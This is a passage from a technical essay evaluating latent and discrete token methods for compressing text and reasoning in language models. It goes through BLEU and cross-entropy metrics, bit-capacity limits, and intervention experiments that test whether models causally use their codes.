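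usually multiplied by 100. The first factor penalises outputs that are too short. Suppose the original is "the committee approved the budget on Friday" and the output ends in "Monday" instead. Six of the seven words match, as do five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four quadruples. The product is 3/7, and its fourth root gives a score of 81.

In a long text, a single mistake lowers the score much less. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens is wrong and the mistakes are scattered at random, a sequence of $n$ tokens contains no mistakes with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the score is about $(1-\varepsilon)^{2.5}$. A score of 99.31 then means one wrong token in about 360, and 96.28 means one in 66.

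BLEU treats all tokens alike. If a reconstruction of a 1,000-token article got all 20 of its one-token numbers wrong and everything else right, it would still score about 95. Dropping the word "not" from one sentence would only lower a perfect score to 99.75, though it could reverse the article's meaning. Conversely, a faithful paraphrase can score close to zero.

Cross-entropy measures how much probability the decoder gives to the right tokens:

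$$\text{CE}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},Z).$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A cross-entropy of 0.13 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of $e^{-0.13}=0.88$. Perplexity is $e^{\text{CE}}$. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

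### Scores under teacher forcing and in free decoding

The formula for cross-entropy includes the true preceding tokens $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$, so it assumes teacher forcing. Teacher forcing can hide the loss of a detail. Suppose an article mentions Eliza five times and the codes don't carry her name. Under teacher forcing, the decoder probably gets the first mention wrong. It then receives the true name in the preceding text and can copy it for the other four mentions, which makes 80 per cent of the names correct. In free decoding, it might write "Ethan" all five times.

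Li and colleagues report BLEU-4 on Wikipedia text for Z-tokens and for the in-context autoencoder, which uses soft tokens:

| Test | Condition | Z-tokens | In-context autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, decoding mode not stated | 4× compression | 99.31 | 98.45 |
| | 8× compression | 96.28 | 93.44 |
| Free decoding, compression ratio not stated | 100 tokens | 58.24 | 29.46 |
| | 200 tokens | 52.23 | 21.88 |
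| | 300 tokens | 46.66 | 14.53 |
| | 400 tokens | 41.84 | 11.27 |
| | 500 tokens | 37.66 | 8.96 |

The first two rows almost certainly use teacher forcing, because the autoencoder would be unlikely to score 98 in one free-decoding test and 29 in another. These rows also include Z-token cross-entropies of 0.04 and 0.13. At 16× compression, the Z-token score drops to 54.3.

The two tests probably differ in more than the decoding mode. If the decoder always writes its most probable token, free decoding is identical to teacher forcing until the first mistake, because the decoder's own tokens up to that point are the true ones. At the 4× error rate of one mistake in 360 tokens, an average of 87 per cent of a 100-token text would come before the first mistake. Even if every later token were wrong, the score would be about 87, well above the reported 58. For 500 tokens, the same calculation gives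 54, compared with the reported 38. At the 8× error rate, the worst-case scores are 51 for 100 tokens and 13 for 500, both below the reported scores. So if mistakes are spread evenly, the free-decoding test must have used stronger compression than the 4× test, harder texts or some random sampling of tokens.

Z-tokens may outperform soft tokens in free decoding because of how the decompressor was trained, not because they are better codes. Li and colleagues trained their decompressor partly on its own predictions, and they credit this training for its better performance in free decoding. A decoder that has learned to recover from its mistakes would score higher even if its input contained the same information.

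They also tested whether a model can continue an article from a compressed beginning. In one setting, its perplexity on the continuation was 30.65 with Z-tokens and 30.42 with the original text. This small gap doesn't show how much the Z-tokens helped, because after the first few words the model can also use the true start of the continuation. The comparison lacks a score for a model given no beginning, or given the Z-tokens of a different article. If such a model had a perplexity of 31, the Z-tokens would have contributed very little.

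### How many bits the codes can hold

We can check the reconstruction scores against the capacity of the codebook. Imagine that a sender wants to transmit a text of $N$ tokens exactly. The sender first transmits its $K$ codes from a codebook of $M$, which takes at most $K\log_2 M$ bits. The receiver runs the decompressor on them and obtains a probability for every possible first word. The sender then specifies the actual word with an arithmetic coder, a standard method that spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on a word of probability $p$. The receiver now knows the true first word and can predict the second, and so on. This is exactly the situation of teacher forcing, so the teacher-forced cross-entropy is the right measure of the remaining cost. Per text token, the total is

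$$\frac{K}{N}\log_2 M+\frac{\text{CE}}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

No lossless method can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the text, so this sum is an upper limit on the entropy.

Li and colleagues publish all the numbers needed for this calculation, though they don't make it themselves. A choice among 8,000 codes carries at most 12.97 bits. At the 8× setting, the average compression ratio was 9.4, so the codes supply at most $12.97/9.4=1.38$ bits per text token. The cross-entropy of 0.13 nats adds 0.19 bits, for a total of about 1.6. At the 4× setting, with a ratio of 5.1 and a cross-entropy of 0.04 nats, the total is 2.6.

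These totals are surprisingly low. The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a reported perplexity of 30.42, or $\log_2 30.42=4.9$ bits per token. This perplexity must be for ordinary prediction of Wikipedia text, because a reconstruction with a cross-entropy of 0.13 would have a perplexity of only 1.14. The larger Qwen3-4B has a perplexity of 16.90, or 4.1 bits per token.

Results for a stronger model allow a rough comparison. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much uncertainty about a text a single trained vector can remove. For Llama-3.1-8B and passages from novels, the vector removed about 4,866 bits, enough to recover passages of 1,568 tokens. The model's uncertainty about such passages is therefore around 3.1 bits per token. Novels differ from encyclopedia articles and the two models divide text into tokens differently,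 but 1.6 bits per token would still be about half the figure for a model 13 times larger.

| Model and text | Bits per text token |
|---|---|
| Z-tokens at 8×, codes plus remaining cross-entropy | 1.6 |
| Z-tokens at 4×, codes plus remaining cross-entropy | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, novels | about 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B alone, Wikipedia | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, Wikipedia | 4.9 |

The figures don't strictly contradict one another, since a model's perplexity also gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the text. But if they all describe the same kind of text, training a small model to emit codes made it compress text three times as efficiently as its own predictions would allow. There are several less remarkable explanations for the figures.

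The texts in the reconstruction test may be easier to predict than those used to measure perplexity. The averaging method also matters. If half the texts had a ratio of 4 and half had a ratio of 14.8, the average ratio would be 9.4, but the codes would supply an average of 2.1 bits per text token instead of 1.4.

The system may also have memorised some of the test articles. Li and colleagues trained it on about 300,000 Wikipedia articles, cut into 1.45 million blocks, and tested reconstruction on Wikipedia too, without describing a separate set of test articles. If the decompressor has memorised an article, a few codes are enough to identify it, since singling out one block in 1.45 million takes only 20.5 bits. But memorisation during this training could hardly account for the whole gap between 4.9 and 1.6 bits per token. With the reported settings, the decompressor's adapter has roughly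 80 million weights, which hold about 1.3 billion bits at 16 bits each. The blocks contain about 1.1 billion tokens after removing overlaps, so the adapter could store little more than one bit per token, while the gap is 3.3 bits. The base model's original training may also have included these articles, though its high perplexity suggests that it can't easily reproduce them.

The decompressor could also have received information other than the code identities. The straight-through formula passes on exactly the embedding of the chosen code, so a correct implementation leaks nothing. But if the evaluation used the weighted average of all code embeddings, or kept vectors that the compressor had stored for attention, the limit of 13 bits per position would no longer apply. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of a continuous vector as $d_{\text{eff}}\log_2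 B$ bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of usable coordinates and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values in each. By this formula, fourteen coordinates with two values each hold 14 bits, which is more than a single Z-token can hold.

The published results don't show which explanation is right. Decompressing from the code numbers alone, in a fresh pass, would rule out a leak, and testing on articles written after the base model's training would rule out memorisation. Kuratov and colleagues guarded against memorisation by including fan fiction published after October 2024, and found almost the same capacity for it as for older books.

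### What the decoder adds

Even without a leak, a decoder can produce correct text that the codes don't specify. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text $x$ given the codes $z$ is

$$p(x\mid z)\propto p(x)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The first factor measures how plausible the text is in general, and the second measures how well it fits the codes. When several texts fit the codes equally well, the most plausible one is the most probable. Suppose the codes convey only that a sentence names a European capital. Suppose also that in texts of this kind the capital is Paris 40 per cent of the time. A decoder that always writes the likeliest city will write "Paris" every time and be right in 40 per cent of cases, even though no code stands for Paris. Its mistakes will also read naturally, so a reader cannot tell from the output alone whether the decoder recovered the city from the codes or guessed it.

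The decoded examples from Discrete Latent Reasoning contain such mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 4-billion-parameter text model used an average of 6.5 latent tokens, compared with 119.8 text tokens for a version trained on written reasoning. Each latent token is one of 10,000 codes, so it can hold at most 13.3 bits. That gives 6.5 tokens at most 86 bits, or about 0.7 bits per text token. A number between 1 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 86 bits are enough for a few numbers and operations, and perhaps a name. The decoder has to supply most of the wording. It doesn't receive the question, so it can't look up names or units there.

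| Problem | Correct detail | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| James runs nine sprints of 60 metres a week | 540 metres | 540 miles |
| Eliza works 45 hours, five of them overtime | Eliza | Ethan, later "they" |
| Two people share nine pizzas | 45 slices each | 45 people at a party |
| Tom sells and buys books | Tom has 39 books | Sarah has 39 books |
| A lemon tree costs $90 and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year | Each lemon sells for $1.50 | 90 lemons earn $135, multiplied by 12 |

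Chang and colleagues call the swapped names and units "inconsequential" because the arithmetic is still correct. They are largely right about the final answers. Changing Eliza's name doesn't change her earnings of $460, and the decoded text contains both parts of her pay, $400 and $60. The decoder is unlikely to have guessed all these numbers, so it probably got them from the codes. The decoded texts about James, the pizzas and Tom also reach the right numbers, which are 540, 45 and 39.

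Unit errors are harder to catch, because a test that checks only the number would not distinguish 540 metres from 540 miles, which is about 1,600 times as far. The reward for useful decoded text is also unlikely to discourage such errors, because the second model that tries to solve the problem from that text also receives the original question and can take the names and units from it. If nobody kept the original of a compressed medical record, confusing milligrams with grams could be fatal.

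The lemon problem is the clearest exception. The decoded calculation leads to $1,620, but the model correctly answers one year. Chang and colleagues describe the wrong figures as noise in the reconstruction and take the correct answer as a sign that the latent reasoning was sound. That is possible, but the model still had the question and could have worked out the answer from it. So the decoder may have misread codes that contained the right numbers, or the codes may never have contained those numbers.

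Someone who reads the decoded text without seeing the question can't tell that James's metres and Eliza's name are wrong. Six printed examples are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

Some tasks are harder to complete by guessing. Li and colleagues compressed prompts from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to a quarter of their length. Their model solved 16.85 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 18.90 per cent for the base model with the full prompts. Solving a problem requires information about which function to write, so the Z-tokens must have carried a good part of the instructions, unless the model could identify well-known problems from a few hints.

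### A long text in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues provide an extreme case of accurate reconstruction without symbols. They trained a separate vector for each text, placing it in front of the text and adjusting its numbers until a frozen language model predicted the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to recover passages of 1,568 tokens with more than 99 per cent of the tokens correct under teacher forcing. That threshold allows up to 15 mistakes per passage.

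They also separated the vector's contribution from the model's own predictions. Their "token gain" is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it. "Information gain" is how much the vector reduces cross-entropy, summed over the text.

| Text, with Llama-3.1-8B | Longest text recovered | Token gain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 | 4,866 bits |
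| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 | 4,541 bits |

The model could recover about twice as many tokens of natural prose as of random words, but the information gain was nearly the same. A vector thus has a roughly fixed capacity, and predictable text uses less of it per token. Guessing can't be the main explanation for accurate reconstruction, because the model also recovered random words, which a language model has no good way to predict. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens.

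The vector therefore holds the information, but it contains nothing like a word. It belongs to one text, so no one can compare its occurrences across texts. It holds about as much information as 375 Z-tokens. Kuratov and colleagues write that the nature of these representations is largely unclear.

High reconstruction scores don't require symbols, even in a general compressor, which has to handle texts it hasn't seen. The soft-token systems in the Z-token comparison are general compressors without a codebook, and at 4× compression three of them scored between 96.29 and 98.45, within about three points of the Z-tokens. A search tailored to each text couldn't show this, because it might find solutions that a general compressor would never learn, and reusable symbols might be the easiest way for a general compressor to handle new texts.

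### Separating the codes from the decoder

To find out how much the codes contribute, a researcher can give the decoder the wrong ones. Codes from another text of similar length are a better control than no codes at all, because a decoder that has never had an empty input may produce nonsense for that reason alone. Suppose a decoder names the right month in 60 per cent of news reports with the correct codes, and in 15 per cent with the codes of another report on the same subject. The correct codes then account for 45 of the 60 percentage points, and the subject and the decoder's habits account for the rest. A second decoder, trained on the same texts without codes, would show how well a model can learn to guess. It would also provide a fairer baseline for the bit budget than the untrained model's perplexity.

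Shuffling the correct codes within a text tests whether their order matters. If the decoded text hardly changes, the codes work like a list of topics. If it becomes incoherent, the result is ambiguous, because shuffling the words of an English sentence can also make it incoherent.

A more specific test is to change one fact in the source, such as replacing "approved" with "rejected", and then compress and decode both versions. As in the shuffle test, the compressor should always choose its highest-scoring code.

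| Codes after the edit | Decoded text | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | The codes don't carry the fact |
| Different | The new fact | The codes carry the fact and the decoder uses it |
| Different | The old fact | The codes changed for another reason, or the decoder ignored the difference |

The best edits make the text less plausible. If an article says that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, a decoder that fills in likely text will write "Paris", which shows that it ignored the stated location or never received it. If the article had said Paris, the same decoder would have appeared to recall it perfectly. For Discrete Latent Reasoning, a researcher could encode two copies of a solution that differ only in the name, one with Eliza and one with Ethan. Identical codes would show that the name is lost before decoding starts, while different codes would mean that the decoder may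 be causing the error.

The published scores should also be broken down by type of content. Names, numbers, dates, units and negations make up a small share of most texts but often determine whether a statement is true. At the 8× setting, a Z-token reconstruction of 1,024 tokens has about 15 wrong tokens under teacher forcing. The reconstruction is excellent if these are mostly words like "the" and "of", but useless as a record if they are mostly dates and amounts. For names, the score should count only the first mention, because teacher forcing shows the decoder the name after that. For negations, it should count both those the decoder drops and those it adds. Each score needs the same comparison with another text's codes, since a decoder that never writes "not" would be right about every sentence without one.

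## Whether the model uses the tokens' content

Even if a set of codes contains a fact, the model answering the question may get its answer from somewhere else, such as the question itself. To find out, a researcher has to change only the codes and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model makes causal use of the codes.

### What "use" can mean

Suppose a model produces six latent tokens before it answers a question about a delivery date, and the gloss of one of them, code 512, is "Friday". If the model fails when the six positions are empty, it needs something there, but any six tokens might do. They could just cue the model to answer or give it room for extra computation. If the model also fails when it receives the six tokens from another problem, the tokens' content matters. A dictionary also requires that replacing code 512 with the code for Monday moves the delivery from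 Friday to Monday and changes nothing else. Code B from the coloured shapes has no such dictionary, even though the content of its symbols matters. Changing any symbol changes the message, but no short gloss for that symbol predicts how.

Consistency scores and most probes don't test any of this, because they measure only how the codes depend on the text. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) drew the same distinction for artificial agents that learn to send each other messages. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents to play simple games with a table of payoffs and a channel for messages. In one scenario, an agent's messages gave information about its next move but had no effect on the other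 agent. An observer could still have compiled an accurate dictionary of these messages.

### Interventions on Discrete Latent Reasoning

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether three systems use the content of their tokens. One was the supervised version of Discrete Latent Reasoning, before reinforcement learning. The other two, Render-of-Thought and CALR, use soft tokens. Render-of-Thought learns to produce vectors that match image features of written reasoning, and CALR is Wei and colleagues' own system.

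They set two requirements for a system of this kind. The first is reliance. With the question $x$ held fixed, taking away the latents $z$ must change the probabilities of the possible answers $y$:

$$p(y\mid x,z)\neq p(y\mid x,\varnothing).$$

The second is reasoning capability. A fixed decoder that receives only the latents must recover a valid derivation of the answer from them.

A model could meet these requirements without using the derivation. For example, it could depend on having its latent positions filled, produce codes that decode into a perfect solution, and still take its answer from the question. Read literally, the reliance requirement is also very easy to meet, since any shift in probability counts, however small. In practice, Wei and colleagues measured accuracy and added tests of content that the two definitions don't include.

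They changed the latents in four ways while keeping the question and the answering model the same. Two of the changes replaced the content, by giving each problem the latents of another problem or giving every problem the same fixed sequence. The other two disrupted the channel itself, by supplying random vectors of the same length as the real ones or removing the latents. They also ran a test that kept the latents but withheld the question from the answering stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 300 GSM8K problems.

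| What the answering stage receives | Discrete Latent Reasoning (supervised) | Render-of-Thought | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and its own latents | 53 | 43 | 64.3 |
| Question and another problem's latents | 53 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Question and one fixed sequence | 53 | 43 | 1.1 |
| Question and random vectors | 52 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Question only | 51 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Its own latents only | 1 | 2 | 61.9 |

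The model in Discrete Latent Reasoning hardly needed its codes. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or six problems out of 300, while removing the question left almost no correct answers. The decoding test showed that the codes carry about half of the arithmetic steps, so they contain information that the model hardly uses.

Using codes from another problem did, however, change 7 per cent of the answers (about 21 problems), though the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If each of 21 changes raised or lowered the score at random, the score could move by up to about three points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the codes' content but not a small one.

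Render-of-Thought failed when its latents were removed or replaced with random vectors, but it did just as well with latents from a different problem. It needs vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but they don't have to come from the problem it is solving. Wei and colleagues call the latents "interchangeable control signals". Chang and colleagues had designed discrete codes partly to fix this weakness, citing earlier analyses in which soft tokens were too similar to one another and had little influence on the answer, but in these tests the discrete codes had even less influence.

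Attention and gradients would have been a poor guide to these results. During answering, Render-of-Thought gave the latents 39 per cent of the attention that went to the question and latents combined, although the latents' content made no difference. Small changes to its latents also affected the answer's loss slightly more than small changes to the question did (the ratio of the gradients was 1.12). For CALR, whose answers depend heavily on the latents' content, the ratio was only 0.26. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Render-of-Thought's latents are nearly the same for every problem, so swapping them barely changes the input. Reports of swap experiments should therefore include how much the replacements differ from the originals. With discrete codes, this only requires counting how many codes the two sequences share.

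### Why a model can learn to bypass its codes

Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which in systems of this kind has the general form

$$-\log p(y\mid x,z)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repr}}(z,c),$$

where $c$ is the written reasoning and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term rewards the right answer, whether the model gets it from $x$ or from $z$. The second makes $z$ represent the reasoning but has nothing to do with answering. A model can do well on both terms without ever using the reasoning in $z$ to produce $y$.

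This explains why a bypass is possible, but not why one developed. In the supervised stage of Discrete Latent Reasoning, the codes come from a correct written solution, so a model that learned to use them could easily reach the answer. Perhaps the relation between the codes and the numbers was too hard to learn. Or the test may have removed useful detail, because Wei and colleagues supplied six pooled codes, whereas the original system determines how many to produce.

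The codes may still have helped during training, even though the finished model doesn't reason through them. Without any codes, the model solved 51 per cent of the problems, about twice the 26 per cent that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer directly solves on the full test set. Learning to predict the codes may have taught the model to work out intermediate results while processing the question.

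Caution is warranted because Wei and colleagues propose CALR as a rival to the system they criticise, and they tested their own reproduction of that system. The reproduction solved 53 per cent of the 300 problems and 44 per cent in the decoding test, compared with the published 48 per cent on the full set. Repeating the tests independently with the original model and its codes would show whether these differences matter.

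They also didn't run the interventions on the reinforcement-trained version, which Chang and colleagues present as their full system. Without the reward for codes that decode into useful text, that version's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.3 to 59.6 per cent. The reward may have led to better answers by improving the codes' content, but it could also have improved the model in some other way.

Chang and colleagues call the codes "a reliable causal carrier of the computation graph", but they base this on decoded examples. Their only test-time intervention forced the reinforcement-trained model to end its latent phase early. Average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems fell from 63.2 to 50.8 per cent with a limit of four codes, and to 60.5 per cent with a limit of ten. They conclude that the model needs more than four latent steps to accumulate the intermediate quantities in these problems.

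The result would also fit a model that needs the positions but not their content, or one that performs badly when the end marker comes at an unexpected place. Still, the 12.4-point loss is much larger than the supervised version's loss without any codes, so reinforcement learning may have made the model depend more on its latent phase. Giving the model codes from other problems would show whether it depends on their content.

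### What changes when the question is hidden

CALR's training keeps the model from bypassing the latents. A separate reader, which never receives the question, has to produce the answer from the latents alone, and its errors train the part of the model that generates the latents. During training, the model's own answering stage also sometimes has to work without the question. As a result, replacing the latents reduced accuracy from 64.3 to 1.4 per cent, even when the question was available.

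That drop alone doesn't show that the latents contain reasoning. If the latents held only the final answer, the model would also fail with another problem's latents and succeed without the question. Wei and colleagues addressed this with a more controlled substitution in CALR, which generates 32 soft tokens in four blocks of eight, with each block depending on the question and the earlier blocks. They paired each problem with a donor problem that had the same final answer but a different first intermediate result.

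Suppose the first problem has three boxes of four pens, and someone takes two pens. The intermediate result is 12 and the answer is 10. In the donor problem, there are three boxes of five pens and someone takes five pens, so the intermediate result is 15 and the answer is also 10. If the second block carries the intermediate result, putting the donor's block into the first problem should change the answer to $15-2=13$. Copying the donor's final answer would give 10.

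After replacing the second block, they had the model regenerate the third and fourth. The reader received the original first two blocks and the new last two, and gave the predicted new answer in 75 per cent of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80 per cent in another. When they replaced the block only in the reader's input and left the later blocks unchanged, the reader gave the predicted new answer in 0.8 per cent of cases. When the donor had the same intermediate result but a different final answer, the reader still gave the original answer in 87.5 and 82.5 per cent of cases, as often as when they replaced a block with itself.

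This is strong evidence that the model carries an intermediate quantity from one block to the next. A test of a dictionary also needs to predict a specific answer, as this experiment did, rather than just a failure. But each block consists of eight continuous vectors from a particular donor problem, so the result doesn't identify a reusable symbol for 15.

### Shuffled and shortened traces

For Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Ramji and colleagues changed the order and length of the latent sequence. In one test, they randomly shuffled the reserved tokens that Qwen3-8B had generated and had the model answer from the shuffled sequence. In another, they cut the sequence off after 32 tokens. For comparison, they shuffled the lines of written reasoning and cut it off after 32 tokens. The scores are percentages on the 500 competition problems.

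| Kind of reasoning | Intact | Shuffled | First 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved tokens, before reinforcement learning | 87.4 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Reserved tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Written, before reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Written, after reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 |

The model responds to the order of its tokens. Shuffling them lowered its score by 4.2 points before reinforcement learning and by 7.8 points after. Shuffling also lowered scores on two other tasks, question answering and general instructions. Since a shuffled sequence has the same length and contains the same tokens, neither the number of positions nor the frequency of each token can account for the whole benefit of the tokens. Ramji and colleagues regard the drop in scores as compelling evidence that the model has learned to compose the new tokens.

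Sensitivity to order doesn't show that single tokens have meanings, because an opaque code can be just as sensitive. In the toy example, swapping the two symbols of a red square gives a green circle in code A and a red triangle in code B. Both codes depend on order, though only code A has meaningful symbols. Conversely, keywords such as "budget", "Friday" and "Paris" can have clear meanings and give the same information in any order.

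A shuffled sequence is also unlike anything the model was trained on, so it could disturb every later hidden state even if no token carried information about the problem. With shuffled tokens the model solved 82.8 per cent of the problems, while a version trained to answer without written reasoning solved 85.8 per cent. This gives some reason to suspect that a wrong trace is worse than none, though the comparison is loose because the two models were trained differently. Truncation is ambiguous in the same way, because it removes tokens, leaves less room for computation and puts the end marker in an unusual place.

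Giving the model an intact sequence from another problem would separate these explanations, because the sequence would have a natural order and length and only its content would be wrong. If accuracy stayed near 90 per cent, the losses in the table would come from the unfamiliar form. If it fell to 80 per cent, the model would need the current problem's tokens. Ramji and colleagues don't report this test.

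They do give two comparisons that bear on whether a choice among symbols helps. Inserting the same pause token 128 times led to 78.6 per cent, below the original model's 82.4 per cent. When they increased the codebook from one symbol to 512, performance rose at first and then levelled off or declined, and 64 symbols worked best overall. So a model that can choose among several symbols does better than one that can only repeat the same symbol. But these comparisons are between separately trained models, and they don't measure what any one symbol contributes to an answer.

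### Compressed documents leave fewer ways round the codes

A reasoning model can see the question while it answers, so it can solve the problem again and ignore its latent tokens. In context compression, the model no longer has the source text, so if the answer depends on a clause in a contract, the model has to get the answer from the codes or from prior knowledge. In a similar situation in the CALR experiments, the reader without access to the question solved 62.5 per cent of the problems from the model's latents and 0.5 per cent from the features of a blank page.

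It is therefore much easier to show that a model relies on the sequence as a whole with Z-tokens than with latent reasoning. The Z-token decompressor has only the codes and its own previous words, and no language model could restore a particular encyclopedia article almost word for word from general knowledge. For question answering, the researcher has to measure how much of the model's performance comes from prior knowledge, using the codes of another document as a control, as in the reconstruction tests.

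Some designs let the model get information without using the codes. If a system compresses old text but keeps recent text in words, the answer may be in the recent text. Token Assorted replaces only the beginning of a chain of thought, so the model can sometimes recover an earlier result from the words that follow. During free decoding, a decompressor can also use its own output. Once it has written "football", it can predict much of the vocabulary of a match report without further information from the codes.

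Even when the decompressor needs the codes as a whole, a single code may have no effect of its own. Two codes may both indicate that a passage is about taxes, so the decompressor needs only one of them. Or a code may affect the output only in combination with others, as in code B. Reconstruction can be almost perfect in both cases. It establishes the first two kinds of use, but not whether the decompressor responds to each token as a gloss would predict.

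### Codes with effects that researchers predicted

The best positive evidence comes from codes inside a language model. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman placed codebooks throughout a network's layers, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab. At each codebook, the network compares its vector with all the code vectors, selects the few most similar ones and passes on only their sum. That part of the network can therefore affect later layers only through the codes.

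They first trained such a model on sequences from an artificial process with 100 states. The process moves from each state to one of ten others with equal probability. Each state appears in the text as two digits, so the model has to combine them to identify the state. In one layer, almost every state received its own code. When a code was active, the process was in the corresponding state more than 97 per cent of the time, a far better match than individual neurons gave.

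The results so far are evidence of signalling. In a test for listening, replacing the active code with another state's code consistently shifted the model's predictions to those that suited the new state. For example, suppose state 42 is followed only by states in the 90s and state 17 only by states in the 30s. If the model has just processed a 4 and a 2 but receives the code for state 17, it should predict a 3 as the next digit instead of a 9.

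This experiment meets most of the requirements for a dictionary. The researchers knew the states before training, so they couldn't invent a meaning to fit each code afterwards. The swap also had a specific predicted effect, and the codes' use matched their influence. The experiment's main limitation is that an artificial process with 100 clearly separate states is much simpler than language. The Stanford AI Lab summary also doesn't include figures for how far the predictions shifted or how often they failed to shift.

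The same researchers trained language models with codebooks and more than 400 million parameters. They found codes that were active in passages about football or dragons. When they switched these codes on while the model was writing, the text turned naturally to the chosen topic. This shows that codes learned from ordinary language can have effects that match the passages where they are active. But topics are broad. A code that makes a story mention dragons might equally stand for fantasy, castles or danger, and the researchers would need narrower predictions to tell these apart. They also selected which codes to switch on, and many others in the larger model had no obvious meaning.

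Latent tokens in a compressor are harder to test because the compressor may spread one fact over several Z-tokens, whereas a code in one of these layers belongs to a known position in the text.

### Swapping one token

A similar experiment can test an individual latent token. It is worth doing only if replacing the whole sequence changes the output, since otherwise replacing one code won't change it either. The researcher picks two codes with glosses of the same kind, written in advance from other texts, such as 512 for "Friday" and 97 for "Monday". The researcher then finds new texts where code 512 occurs and the decompressed version mentions a Friday, replaces 512 with 97, keeps all the other codes and decompresses again. The hit rate is the share of these texts in which Friday becomes Monday.

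A hit should leave the rest of the text alone. Before the swap, the researcher therefore lists other facts in each text, such as names, amounts and places, and afterwards counts how many have changed. In free decoding, one different word can alter everything after it, so it helps to measure the effect under teacher forcing too, where the code is the only difference between the two versions. If $z$ is the original sequence and $z'$ the one with the swap, the effect at the place where the day appears is

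$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(\text{Monday}\mid z')}{p(\text{Friday}\mid z')}-\log\frac{p(\text{Monday}\mid z)}{p(\text{Friday}\mid z)} .$$

In an invented example, the probabilities of Friday and Monday are 0.90 and 0.02 before the swap, and 0.30 and 0.60 after it. Then $\Delta$ is $0.69+3.81=4.5$, which means the ratio of Monday's probability to Friday's has risen by a factor of 90.

For each text, the researcher also replaces 512 with a control code with an unrelated gloss, which should not produce a Monday. This helps show whether the changes depend on the meaning of 97 or only on the size of the disturbance. The control should be about as common as 97, because a rare code may disrupt the decompressor by being unfamiliar. Its vector should also be about as far from 512's vector as 97's is, because a more distant vector changes the input more.

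The following results are invented, with 200 texts for each kind of swap. The last row is for code 733, which also seems to affect the day but is really a fragment of an opaque code.

| Swap | The day changes | It changes to the predicted day | Other facts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 to 97 | 66% | 62% | 8% |
| 512 to a matched control | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| 733 to a code with the gloss "Monday" | 72% | 12% | 30% |

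For code 512, the hit rate is 59 points above the control rate, with a margin of error of about seven, and the side effects are hardly greater than with a control code. Code 733 changes the day more often, so it would rank higher in a test that measured only whether the day changes. But if the day changes in 72 per cent of texts and the six other days are equally likely, Monday would appear in 12 per cent of texts by chance. The decompressor therefore depends on code 733, but the code's gloss is no help in predicting the result.

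An average can also hide differences between kinds of text. Suppose the 124 hits for code 512 consist of 72 in 80 contracts (90 per cent), 48 in 80 news stories (60 per cent) and 4 in 40 recipes (10 per cent). The gloss fits contracts well but rarely fits recipes, where the code may have another sense or none. The researcher should choose the kinds of text before the test and report each rate separately, because a corpus with many contracts would otherwise make the code look more stable than it is. Swapping in the other direction, from 97 to 512 in texts about a Monday, helps rule out the possibility that the decompressor tends to write "Monday" whenever its input is unusual.

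These swaps test only the decompressor. To test the compressor, the researcher can change Friday to Monday in the source text and check whether code 97 replaces code 512. If it does, and swapping the codes also has the predicted effect, then the compressor and decompressor use the two codes in the same way. If the compressor changes five other codes instead, the dictionary entry may describe a response that the decompressor has learned but that the compressor rarely triggers.

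A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. Another code may carry the same fact, or the compressor may never produce the new sequence, since each code depends on the ones before it. To find codes that may carry the day together, a tester can change the day in the source text and note which codes change. If replacing all of these codes turns Friday into Monday but replacing any one of them does not, the codes carry the day jointly, and the dictionary should have an entry for the combination.

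A random sample of 100 codes is enough to estimate how many codes in a codebook of 8,000 respond as their glosses predict, without testing all of the roughly 64 million possible kinds of swap. With 200 texts per code, and one predicted swap and one control swap in each text, the test requires 40,000 decompressions, plus 20,000 of the unchanged sequences. The sample has to be random because researchers who choose the codes themselves will tend to pick codes that already look meaningful.

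## Whether tokens combine in a regular way

A dictionary of latent tokens would be little use if it worked only for sequences that someone had already checked. English speakers understand "the mayor sued the orchestra" the first time they read it because they know the words and how English combines them. If a codebook had this property, called compositionality, a reader could interpret new sequences from the entries for single tokens. Swapping the code for "Friday" with the code for "Monday" tests only a small part of this, because it doesn't show whether the codes record who sued whom or what a "not" applies to.

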